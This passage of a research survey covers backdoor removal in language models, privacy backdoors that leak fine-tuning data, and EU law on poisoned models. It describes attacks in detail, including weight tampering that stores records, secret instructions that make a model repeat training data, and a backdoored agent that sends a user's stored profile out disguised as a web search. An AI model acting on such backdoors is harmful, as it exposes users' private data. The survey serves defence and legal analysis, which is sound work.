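Setting α = 0.5 halves any change found only in the suspect model, and the remaining change may be too small to keep the backdoor working. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a clean model on less than 10% of the training data and merge it with the suspect one. They also add explanations of key words to the user's prompt to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. They report that this reduces attack success by up to 98% against attacks that include weight editing, several triggers at once, and triggers based on topic or style.

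This approach depends on favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender gave an outside company the original pretrained model and the data, and received a poisoned version back. The defender therefore has a clean model to start from and lacks only the computing power to repeat the whole fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin may have no related clean model to merge it with. If the poison was introduced during pretraining, an otherwise clean model built from the same base would contain it too.

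### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

Pruning and orthogonalisation both compare activations with and without a trigger, and assume that whatever changes is responsible for the payload. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., September 2026) showed that this assumption can be wrong. It used sparse autoencoders to study the language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as French text or a particular phrase.

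The team first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. The translation requests helped rule out features that merely represent French or German. The team then tested each candidate by switching it off when the trigger was present and adding it to the activations when the trigger was absent.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention part detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score of 1.0. But turning off the attention features selected there did not reduce the language switching, and adding one produced French in only 1% of ordinary prompts. Features in the residual stream at the same layer detected the trigger almost as well and did control the behaviour. Turning them off reduced French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French in 89% of ordinary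 prompts.

The attention feature activates when the trigger is present, but the later layers evidently don't need it to choose the language. The model may carry the same information along another route. Deleting the feature would remove a good way to detect the trigger and leave the backdoor working. Similarly, the accuracy of the probes for sleeper agents does not show that editing the weights along the probe's direction would repair the model.

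Switching a feature off can also stop a payload even if adding the feature doesn't reliably produce it. For the German trigger, switching off residual features reduced German output from 92% to 0%, but in a layer-by-layer test, adding a feature never produced German in more than 1% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. A defender mainly needs to know whether switching a feature off stops the payload.

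The French and German backdoors shared some of the features that detect their triggers, which fits the results on planted backdoors. In the 8-billion-weight model, 13 of the 27 layers with suitable features had at least one strong feature that reacted to both triggers. In the 1-billion-weight model, none of the 10 such layers did. If sharing generally grows with model size, planted backdoors might work better on larger models, but one pair of models is too little to establish such a trend.

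Sparse autoencoders do not yet solve the problem of an unknown trigger. Some were trained without any triggered text and still contained useful language features, but identifying the backdoor's features required comparing prompts with and without the trigger.

### Harder tests

The next table shows what each method requires and whether its developers tested it under three harder conditions. An informed attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it.

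| Method | What the defender needs | Informed attacker | Trigger based on meaning | Backdoor from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Access to activations while the model runs | No | No | No |
| Planted backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues | The attacker's aim | No | Style and sentence structure, but not topic | No |
| Planted backdoor, Bouger and colleagues | A removable backdoor that affects the model in a similar way | No | No | Yes |
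| Weight orthogonalisation | The trigger | No | No | No |
| Neuron pruning | The attacker's aim | No | No | No |
| Merging | A clean base model and some clean data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | The trigger | No | No | Yes |

Merging has the best record against difficult attacks, but it also has the most requirements. Planting backdoors has a serious weakness against an attacker who knows about the defense. Both teams point out that such an attacker could try to build a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of any backdoor a defender is likely to plant. Iwahana and colleagues consider this hard, because the attacker has no control over the repair and may have released the model before the defender plants anything. But the attacker may not need to know exactly which backdoor the defender will plant. The fixed-sentence backdoors of Bouger and colleagues survived most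 attempts at indirect removal, although they weren't designed to.

The coding-agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which came from pretraining and survived clean post-training, would be a hard test for all these repairs. Its payload is a nearly fixed command, so it is more like the fixed sentences that were hard to remove than the language switches that disappeared together.

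## Pretrained models altered to leak personal data

Repairing a backdoored model can restore its behaviour but cannot undo a leak of private data. Suppose a hospital downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on patient records. Even if the records never leave the hospital's computers, they may not be safe, because whoever published the model may have altered its weights so that fine-tuning stores some of the records in a form an attacker can recover later. Researchers call this kind of model poisoning a privacy backdoor. Often the fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor, so there is no trigger phrase that a scanner could reconstruct from the downloaded weights.

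### Weights that store individual records

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, exploited the way training changes a neuron. Each neuron has a list of weights and one extra number, its bias. In the simplest training method, training on one record adds the record, multiplied by some number, to the weights, and adds that number to the bias. If the model represents a record as (3, 1, 2) and the number is 0.1, the weights change by (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and the bias by 0.1. Anyone who knows the neuron's values before and after can recover the record by dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias.

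In a normal model, many training records activate each neuron, so their effects on its weights mix. Feng and Tramèr altered the weights so that only a few records could activate certain neurons, and each of these neurons usually stopped activating after it had stored one record. Later training then didn't change the stored copy. The attacker needs access to the fine-tuned weights to read it, which could happen, for instance, if a hospital shares its model with other hospitals.

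The method worked on two well-known models. After the language model BERT learned to classify 5,452 short questions, Feng and Tramèr recovered 16 sentences from its weights in one run. At least 13 of them contained a complete training question, sometimes with stray words at the end. They also recovered recognisable grey copies of training photographs from an image classifier. They recovered dozens of examples in total but report no overall capture rate. The 16 sentences amount to 0.3% of the questions, but even 16 leaked patient records would be serious for a hospital.

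The tampering also lowered accuracy. On one set of photographs, the poisoned classifier reached 82.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 95.0% for the original model. A hospital that fine-tuned a second model from another source might notice such a gap, although an attacker could hide it by starting from a larger model. Some fine-tuning runs also failed completely, and the results exclude them. Feng and Tramèr tried to recover records this way only from classifiers, and they tested BERT and the image classifier only after full fine-tuning, not LoRA.

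Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, applied the idea to text generators, in a setting that gives the attacker more control. In federated learning, several hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their records. Each trains its own copy and sends only the weight changes to a central server. Here the attacker is the server, which sends the hospitals a corrupted adapter, a small set of extra weights to train. The adapter reserves a separate neuron for each record. Shi and colleagues reconstructed 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning examples, with their meaning largely intact, from models including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The attack worked even when encryption let the server see only the sum of the hospitals' weight changes. In the standard test, however, the attacker had public data similar to the private records.

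A hospital can check for this tampering before training a model. *TriShield* (2026) checks the adapter for rows of weights that are nearly identical, rows whose values hardly vary, and biases that are almost all the same. The method needs no clean reference model, but it looks for patterns left by one particular attack, and an attacker who knew about it would try to avoid them.

### Membership inference

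Attackers can also use membership inference, which developers use to test unlearning, to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's record. If a clinic fine-tuned a model only on the records of patients with HIV, showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The attacker needs the record, or a good guess at it, and access to the model's outputs. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the simplest test flags a record if its probability is above some threshold.

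Two rates describe how well such a test works. The true-positive rate is the share of training records it correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly flags.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, poisoned weights to make this test easier. Unlike Feng and Tramèr's main attack, theirs does not require access to the fine-tuned weights. They trained language models to memorise a list of target records before release. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's memory of the targets that are in the victim's data and weakens its memory of the rest. For image models they did the reverse, making the model unusually bad at the targets. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

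| Model | Fine-tuning data | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | Encyclopaedia text with added personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT | Hospital notes with added patient records | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| CLIP | Photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |

The added patients were invented, and each had a rare disease. The personal details in the first test each appeared ten times, which makes them easier to memorise than a record that appears once.

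How much an attacker can learn also depends on how many of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were patients in the hospital's training set. At the rates for ClinicalBERT, an attacker using the poisoned model would correctly flag 93 patients and wrongly flag 99 other people. With a clean model, the attacker would flag only 2 patients and still wrongly flag 99 other people, so a flag would reveal little about whether someone was in the data.

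Records that were not on the target list also became more exposed, with a true-positive rate of 66.4% for GPT-Neo. (The paper prints 0.664%, but this and the figures beside it are fractions with a percent sign added by mistake.) A hospital testing the quality of the clean and poisoned ClinicalBERT models before fine-tuning would have picked the poisoned one, because its prediction error on hospital notes was much lower (1.42 against 5.01).

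The fine-tuning method made a large difference. The true-positive rate for GPT-Neo fell from 87.4% to 32.6% with LoRA and to 4.9% with a 4-bit version of QLoRA, though predictions became somewhat worse. It would be unwise to rely on these methods for protection. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) used unlearning as the attack, making a model worse at garbled versions of the target records so that fine-tuning overfits to the real ones. They report that this increased leakage in almost all their tests, which included LoRA and QLoRA.

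### Recovering text through queries

An attacker who can only send queries may still recover whole passages. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. After someone else fine-tuned the models, the same instruction made them repeat questions from the new owner's data, which in a hospital could be messages from patients. The models had 3 to 32 billion weights, and the fine-tuning data contained 5,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word, and 94.9% when they knew the first word of every question.

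An auditor can try asking the model for its training data in plain language. When the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence, a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the questions from the poisoned model and 4.6% from a clean one, a clear warning of poisoning. When the secret instruction was nonsense, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, too close to the clean model's figure to prove poisoning.

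Longer fine-tuning made this backdoor worse, although it weakens some others, because the model memorised the private questions more thoroughly. The attack depends on training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. Training it to predict only the answers should weaken the attack, though any patient records in the answers would still be at risk.

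The code supplied with a model can also steal data. This is malware rather than model poisoning, but it defeats some of the same precautions. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in such code that found passwords and similar secrets during fine-tuning and made the model memorise them. They later recovered more than 98% of the planted secrets by querying the model. Four code scanners and two language models checked the code and did not flag it. The most direct defence is to refuse to run code supplied with a model, but nearly half of the 60 most popular text generators on Hugging Face require users to run it.

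### Poisoned data that exposes other people's records

An attacker can also increase leakage through data poisoning, by contributing training examples without altering the pretrained weights. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few poisoned examples can expose someone else's record.

To see why, suppose a simple classifier labels each picture by a majority vote among the most similar training pictures. An attacker can test whether a certain picture is in the data by adding copies of it, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly, so that the wrong label wins by one vote. If the real picture is also in the data, it tips the vote the other way, so the classifier's answer reveals whether it is there. Mislabelled copies can similarly make a neural network's output depend more heavily on one record, even though the network doesn't count votes.

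In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, eight poisoned examples raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a language model, finding a secret six-digit number typically took 9,018 guesses, but 64 poisoned sentences reduced this to 230.

When hospitals pool data under encryption, none of them can read the others' records during training, but the encryption doesn't check what each hospital contributes. Tramèr and colleagues found that a participant who supplied half of the data could cut the error rate of membership inference on everyone else's records by a factor of eight.

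### Agents that send out stored user data

A privacy backdoor can also target what people tell a model after deployment. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned four models to disclose private information more freely when the input contained a trigger. Without the trigger, the models handled private information normally, so they would have passed a standard privacy test.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* gave tools to backdoored models. When a request contained certain ordinary words from one field, such as dementia care, the agent read the user's stored profile and sent it to the attacker's server, hidden in what looked like a web search. In three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, this happened in more than 94% of triggered requests. With two-word triggers, it happened in at most 0.3% of unrelated requests. All the user data was synthetic.

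The attacker's server can also return text that nudges the agent to ask for more details. The paper estimates that five rounds could yield 7.8 of 10 personal details if the user always cooperates, but only 2.6 if the user has a 50% chance of continuing each time. These figures are calculated, not measured, and they look too high. The paper's formula gives only 5 to 6.5 details in the first case.

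The two security filters in the study inspected incoming search results, not the outgoing request that carried the stolen data. The paper therefore recommends limiting agents to approved addresses and checking outgoing requests for long encoded strings or stored user data. It also suggests requiring explicit permission for an agent to read private memory and contact an outside server in the same task. The study did not test any of these measures. A short list of approved addresses seems the most dependable, because it works no matter how the agent disguises the data.

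### How differential privacy limits a leak

For training data, there is a defence that doesn't require anyone to find the tampering. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whatever weights the training started from. Its definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

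S can be any set of possible models. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often around 0.00001.

To apply this to membership inference, let S be all the models for which the attacker's test would flag a certain record. If D contains the record, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate. If D′ lacks it, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. So

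true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The next table uses a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The last column is based on an attacker testing 1,000 people whose records the hospital used and 100,000 whose records it didn't. At that rate, the attacker would get about 10 false alarms.

| Budget ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Patients correctly flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
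| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.55% | about 6 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% | about 300 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 81% | about 810 |
| 10 | 22,026 | no limit | 1,000 |

The attacker's list would consist almost entirely of false alarms with a budget of 1, but could be almost entirely correct with a budget of 9.

The usual way to train with differential privacy, called DP-SGD, changes each training step:

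1. Calculate a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise.
4. Use the result to update the weights.

A neuron built to store a record can do so only if that record makes a large and exact change to the neuron's weights. The second step limits the size of the change, and the third adds noise to it. Tramèr and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even when some of the training data is poisoned. However, it depends on code that has not been tampered with, and Li and colleagues warn that malicious code shipped with a model could turn the protection off. The protection also doesn't cover details that a user gives an agent after training.

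The budget normally applies to each record rather than each person. If a patient has ten records in the data, a budget of 1 per record allows up to 10 for the patient, and the table gives no limit for a budget of 10. A hospital should therefore treat all of a patient's records as a single unit when it sets the budget.

### Loose budgets and the cost of tight ones

Developers often choose loose privacy budgets because they expect the real leak to be far below the theoretical limit. That limit covers an attacker who watches every training step and a record that alone controls certain weights, both unlikely with an ordinary model. Feng and Tramèr mention a production system with a budget above 8.

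A poisoned pretrained model can cause a privacy leak that would otherwise be unlikely. Feng and Tramèr altered a small image classifier so that one target record was almost the only one to change certain weights in each training step. For an attacker who could only query the finished model, the leak reached 64% to 73% of the theoretical privacy budget, for budgets from 1 to 8. At a budget of 8, the leak was about 5.8, which means the right test would be over 300 times as likely to flag the record if the victim had trained on it than if not. They calculated the leak from the backdoor's design instead of repeating the attack thousands of times, and most of the model's layers were frozen, which made the backdoor easier to build. Still, a hospital that doesn't trust the source of its model should assume that the whole budget can leak.

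Smaller budgets make the model less useful because the noise also hides what the hospital wants it to learn. When Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned only the last layer of their classifier, its accuracy fell from 42.0% with a budget of 3 to 36.4% with a budget of 1. Zhang and colleagues saw a far larger drop when they fine-tuned a poisoned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 mathematics problems. The last column shows how much of a training question the attacker reproduced in the best of ten attempts.

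| Budget ε | Accuracy on new problems | Share of question reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 14.0% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Training also used about 1.5 times as much time and memory. Li and colleagues found that a budget of 4 stopped their attack completely but removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning.

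A privacy budget of 100 stopped the extraction, even though any budget above about 9 permits near-perfect membership inference by the worst possible attack. Zhang and colleagues had not designed their attack to get past the noise. A loose budget can therefore block a known attack and still fail against a new one. The same amount of noise should reduce the benefit of fine-tuning less for an organisation with far more data, because more records can contribute to each step. A hospital with only a few thousand records may find that a safe budget removes most of that benefit, in which case it is better off with a model from a source it trusts.

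### After a leak

A hospital that discovers a privacy backdoor can take its model offline and repeat the fine-tuning on a trustworthy pretrained model, using differential privacy. It can also change any passwords or access keys that were in the data. If it published the fine-tuned weights, it can withdraw them, but other people may have kept copies, and unlearning the records in the hospital's own copy does not remove them from the others.

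The hospital cannot take back records that the attacker has already read, and patients cannot change their medical histories as they would a leaked password. The hospital can still try to find out whose records leaked. It should keep the original download, the fine-tuned weights and the query logs. Comparing the original and fine-tuned weights would let the hospital read the stored records, just as it lets an attacker read them. If the attacker extracted records by querying the model, the logs may show what the model output. This evidence would also help the hospital decide whom it has to notify of the breach.

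## What European law requires when a model has been poisoned

European data-protection law may require a hospital to report a leak of patient records. The law also applies when poisoning makes a model spread a falsehood about someone, but the developer's duties are less clear in that case. Suppose an attacker publishes web pages falsely claiming that a schoolteacher named Anna Berg was convicted of fraud. A developer collects the pages with other web text and trains a chatbot on them, and the chatbot repeats the claim to anyone who asks about her.

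Two European laws are relevant, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the developer. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products.

### Accuracy and security under the GDPR

A false statement about Berg can still be personal data, since otherwise the GDPR's right to have false data corrected would be pointless. Article 5(1)(d) requires the developer to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. This applies whether the false claim came from an attacker or from the model's own error. A developer fooled by an attacker has not automatically broken the rule, but it can hardly claim to be unaware of the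 error after Berg complains.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published two relevant documents in 2025. Both interpret Regulation 2018/1725, which applies similar principles to those institutions, so they don't bind private companies. In *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (October 2025), the EDPS tells institutions to check the content of training datasets, including those from third parties, and to use only trusted sources. The EDPS also recommends monitoring the system's output, having testers attack the system, and reconsidering its use if the institution cannot keep the data accurate.

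The *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (November 2025), issued by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists data poisoning and model poisoning as security threats. The EDPS recommends testing with unusual cases and adversarial examples, and asking suppliers how they protected the model's integrity during development. The guidance also distinguishes legal accuracy from statistical accuracy, which is the share of a system's answers that are correct. A chatbot could answer 99.99% of questions about people correctly and still violate Berg's rights by giving false information about Berg.

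This advice would only partly help Berg. Testers would find the claim only if they asked about her, which is unlikely because she is a private person. If the claim appeared only after a trigger, even asking about her might not reveal it. Using only trusted sources would have kept the planted pages out, but it would also exclude most of the web text that developers use for pretraining. The EDPS has separately warned that collecting web data without assessing the reliability of its sources may violate the accuracy principle.

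Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that it was adequate. Berg's developer would therefore need records of how it chose its sources and what its filters removed.

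### When poisoning is a personal data breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The EDPS applies the same definition to EU institutions. It warns that compromised training data can lead to such a breach and gives data poisoning as an example.

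It is doubtful that the Berg case fits the definition. The attacker put false pages on the public web, and the developer copied them. The attacker didn't break into the developer's systems or change its records. This looks more like a failure of data quality than a breach of security, although a regulator could argue that taking in unchecked text is itself a security failure. The EDPS does not discuss this distinction.

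The table applies the definition to several attacks. The answers are an interpretation, not settled law.

| What the attacker did | Breach of the controller's security? | Effect on personal data | Personal data breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published false pages that the developer collected | Doubtful | Added false data about Berg | Doubtful |
| Broke into the developer's storage and changed a record about Berg | Yes | Altered it | Yes |
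| Broke in and edited the finished model's weights | Yes | Altered it, if weights can contain personal data | Disputed |
| Published a poisoned model that the developer downloaded | Doubtful | Added false data, if weights can contain it | Doubtful |
| Used a privacy backdoor to extract a hospital's fine-tuning data | Yes | Disclosed it | Yes |

If there is a breach, Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A false conviction can cost someone a job, so this exception would rarely apply. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell Berg.

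Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a controller is aware of a breach, and the 72 hours begin, once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A false answer alone does not provide that certainty, because chatbots also give false answers when no one has attacked them. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal after confusing him with the cases he had covered.

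Suppose Berg complains on Monday, and at 3 p.m. on Tuesday the developer finds in its access logs that an intruder changed a file about her. The developer then has until 3 p.m. on Friday to report the breach. It can send missing details later, such as how far the poison has spread, but it cannot delay the deadline by putting off the investigation.

### Whether weights contain personal data

In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relations, which the authority said no longer contain a record of any particular person. It did not accept that extracting some training text from a model proves otherwise. In its view, the GDPR covers training and a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but merely storing the weights is not processing of personal data, so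 people's rights to access, correction and erasure don't extend to the model itself.

Five months later, the EDPB (2024) took a different position in Opinion 28/2024. It stated that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be insignificant:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data the developer used.
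- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

Authorities must consider all the means the controller or others are reasonably likely to use. The controller needs evidence that a model meets this standard, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. The EDPB's opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts.

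Berg's model fails the test, because anyone can obtain the planted claim by asking about her. The test is harder to apply if an attacker edits the claim directly into the weights, because the test refers to people whose data was used to develop the model, and the developer may never have used any data about Berg. If a model contains a privacy backdoor, the developer may try the usual extraction attacks without success and report in good faith that the model is anonymous, even though an attacker with the secret instruction can still recover training text.

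The EDPB's position is more convincing. Hamburg's argument is about the form in which a model stores information, but that matters little if a user can retrieve the information with a simple question. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the models that Feng and Tramèr altered to store whole training sentences in their weights, although Hamburg was writing about ordinary models.

The two views lead to different remedies. On Hamburg's view, Berg can demand that the chatbot stop repeating the claim, and a reliable filter would satisfy that demand. The developer would still have to deal with the planted pages in its training data. On the EDPB's view, the weights may also contain false data about her, so her rights can extend to the weights. A filter would leave that data in place.

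The difference matters most for open-weight models. In Hamburg's view, a company that downloads the model holds no personal data about Berg until its own service outputs the claim, but in the EDPB's view it may hold inaccurate data about her as soon as it has the model.

An authority can also act if the training itself was unlawful. The law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists fines, limits on processing, erasing the dataset and retraining the model among the possible measures. But if the finished model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use, according to the EDPB's 2025 slides on the opinion.

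### Rectification and erasure

Article 16 of the GDPR gives Berg a right to rectification. Article 17 gives her a right to erasure on certain grounds, including unlawful processing. The developer normally has one month to respond. Once the developer has found the planted pages, deleting them is simple, but correcting the model is harder.

According to the EDPS, institutions have to change a model trained on false data only if the model itself contains the data or allows someone to infer it. They may then have to retrain the model. The EDPS gives the example of a chatbot that makes false statements about an employee's work history. The institution finds no source for the error and at first replies that it cannot correct the error. After the employee sends the full conversation, the institution gives the model a new instruction that prevents it from repeating them.

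A full conversation would be even more useful in a poisoning case, because it might contain the trigger. But an instruction not to mention Berg's conviction, the remedy in this example, would be weaker, because the planted claim would remain in the weights and a backdoor might override the instruction.

In its November guidance, the EDPS suggests unlearning as a way to correct or erase data, with output filtering as a fallback. It acknowledges that only full retraining offers strong guarantees. Even retraining can fail if the developer has missed some of the poisoned data.

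The EDPS also considers it impossible to identify which weights in a deep neural network represent one person's data. This is somewhat overstated, because researchers can locate and edit some individual facts, although the edits do not always change the model's answers to related questions.

### The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

A pending case shows how hard it can be to get a model corrected, although it does not involve poisoning. A Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the *Complaint* (2025) by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation that represents him, he is a private person whom nobody has ever accused of a crime. The answer did give his home town and number of sons correctly. noyb treats the story as a hallucination, a falsehood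 that the model made up.

In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine. By then OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer produced the false story. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb argues that the false data may still be in the system.

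OpenAI had taken a similar approach to an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth. Christakis notes in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* that noyb filed that complaint in Austria. According to noyb, the company replied that it could block the date for certain prompts but could not correct it.

noyb wanted Norway to decide the Holmen case, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has nevertheless become the lead authority. In late November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no new entry since 30 June 2025.

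There is also a dispute about whether the GDPR covers every hallucination. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen point out that hallucinations do not reproduce false training data, and question whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Their objection is much weaker in Berg's case, because the planted pages contained both her name and the false conviction.

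However, noyb's preferred remedy would be less dependable for Berg. Fine-tuning might stop the model from making the claim in answer to ordinary questions but not when a prompt contains the trigger, much as safety training failed to remove backdoors in the sleeper-agent experiments.

### For and against output filters

An output filter checks each answer and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. The developer can add one quickly, without knowing whether poisoning caused the problem or risking damage to the rest of the model. A company that uses someone else's model through an online service cannot change the weights, but it can add a filter.

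noyb objects that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users, so hiding a false statement does not correct it. This objection is strong if the weights contain personal data, as the EDPB thinks possible. If Hamburg is right that they do not, it carries much less weight.

Filters also have practical weaknesses. A filter that searches for Berg's name will miss an answer that identifies her only by her school and subject, and blocking the name will also hide correct information about other people called Anna Berg. The filter's list may have to link her to the alleged fraud, which means storing more sensitive data about her. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

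A filter also cannot stop a false fact from influencing a decision. If a company uses the model to score job applicants, the model might give Berg a lower score because of the false conviction without mentioning it, and the filter would have only a number to check.

A filter is therefore a sensible first step for an online chatbot while the developer looks for the planted pages and tries to repair the model. It is a poor permanent solution if others can download the weights or if the model helps make decisions about people.

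### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act deals with poisoning more directly. Paragraph 5 of *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning and model poisoning.

The Act defines model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". This includes cases where a company fine-tunes a poisoned model it downloaded. The definition does not clearly include cases where an attacker breaks into a server and edits a finished model, but the general duty to withstand attacks covers them. The EDPS defines model poisoning more broadly, to include any malicious change to a model's weights or architecture.

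Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems and mainly binds their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems are either used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or part of products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as certain medical devices. A general chatbot that repeats the claim about Berg would not normally be high-risk, but a recruitment tool built on the same model usually would be. The tool's provider would then have to address poisoning even if another company had trained the model.

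These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore keep using an older recruitment tool that never has to meet Article 15(5).

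The cause of an error also determines which part of Article 15 applies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change unexpectedly with or without an attacker. If the model falsely said Berg had been convicted because a newspaper archive confused her with someone else, the error would fall under paragraph 4, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults. If an attacker planted the false claim, paragraph 5 applies. A provider may not know which happened, so it needs to prepare for both.

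### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as a possible systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

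Unlike Article 15(5), Article 55 does not mention poisoning. Its cybersecurity duty clearly covers an intruder who edits weights on the provider's servers. It less clearly covers an attacker who publishes false web pages, because that attacker never touches the provider's systems. The testing duty could cover this kind of poisoning if the poisoning creates a systemic risk. A backdoor in a widely used coding agent might create one, but a false claim about one schoolteacher probably would not.

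### What a provider can prove

Both laws mostly require "appropriate", "adequate" or "reasonable" measures and set no minimum detection rate for poisoned models, so a provider has to justify its choices with technical evidence. The table compares the main duties with the evidence that current methods can supply.

| Duty | What a provider can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (GDPR) | The model no longer repeats the claim in tests | No other wording or trigger brings it back |
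| Security (GDPR) | Access logs, checks on sources, hashes and signatures | All the text it collected was free of poison |
| Erasure (GDPR) | It deleted the known documents and retrained the model | It found every poisoned document |
| Anonymity, if the provider claims it | Known extraction attacks failed | No secret instruction can extract the data |
| Poisoning measures for high-risk systems (AI Act) | Scans with known error rates and a plan for responding to attacks | The model has no backdoor |
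| Cybersecurity for models with systemic risk (AI Act) | Protected weights and infrastructure, and results of attack tests | The weights were clean before it protected them |

Article 15(3) requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A buyer would learn little about poisoning from these levels, because ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it. Results from poisoning scans would be more useful, provided they included false positive rates and a list of the backdoors tested.

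A provider can also measure how well a correction worked. If it asks the corrected chatbot about Berg in 3,000 randomly chosen wordings and never gets the false claim, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the claim appears in fewer than 0.1% of answers to similar questions, because 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001. If people ask about her 500 times a year, that is at most one false answer every two years on average. If they ask about another politician a million times a year, the same test result could still mean up to 1,000 false answers a year. Neither estimate covers questions containing a trigger that was not in the test.
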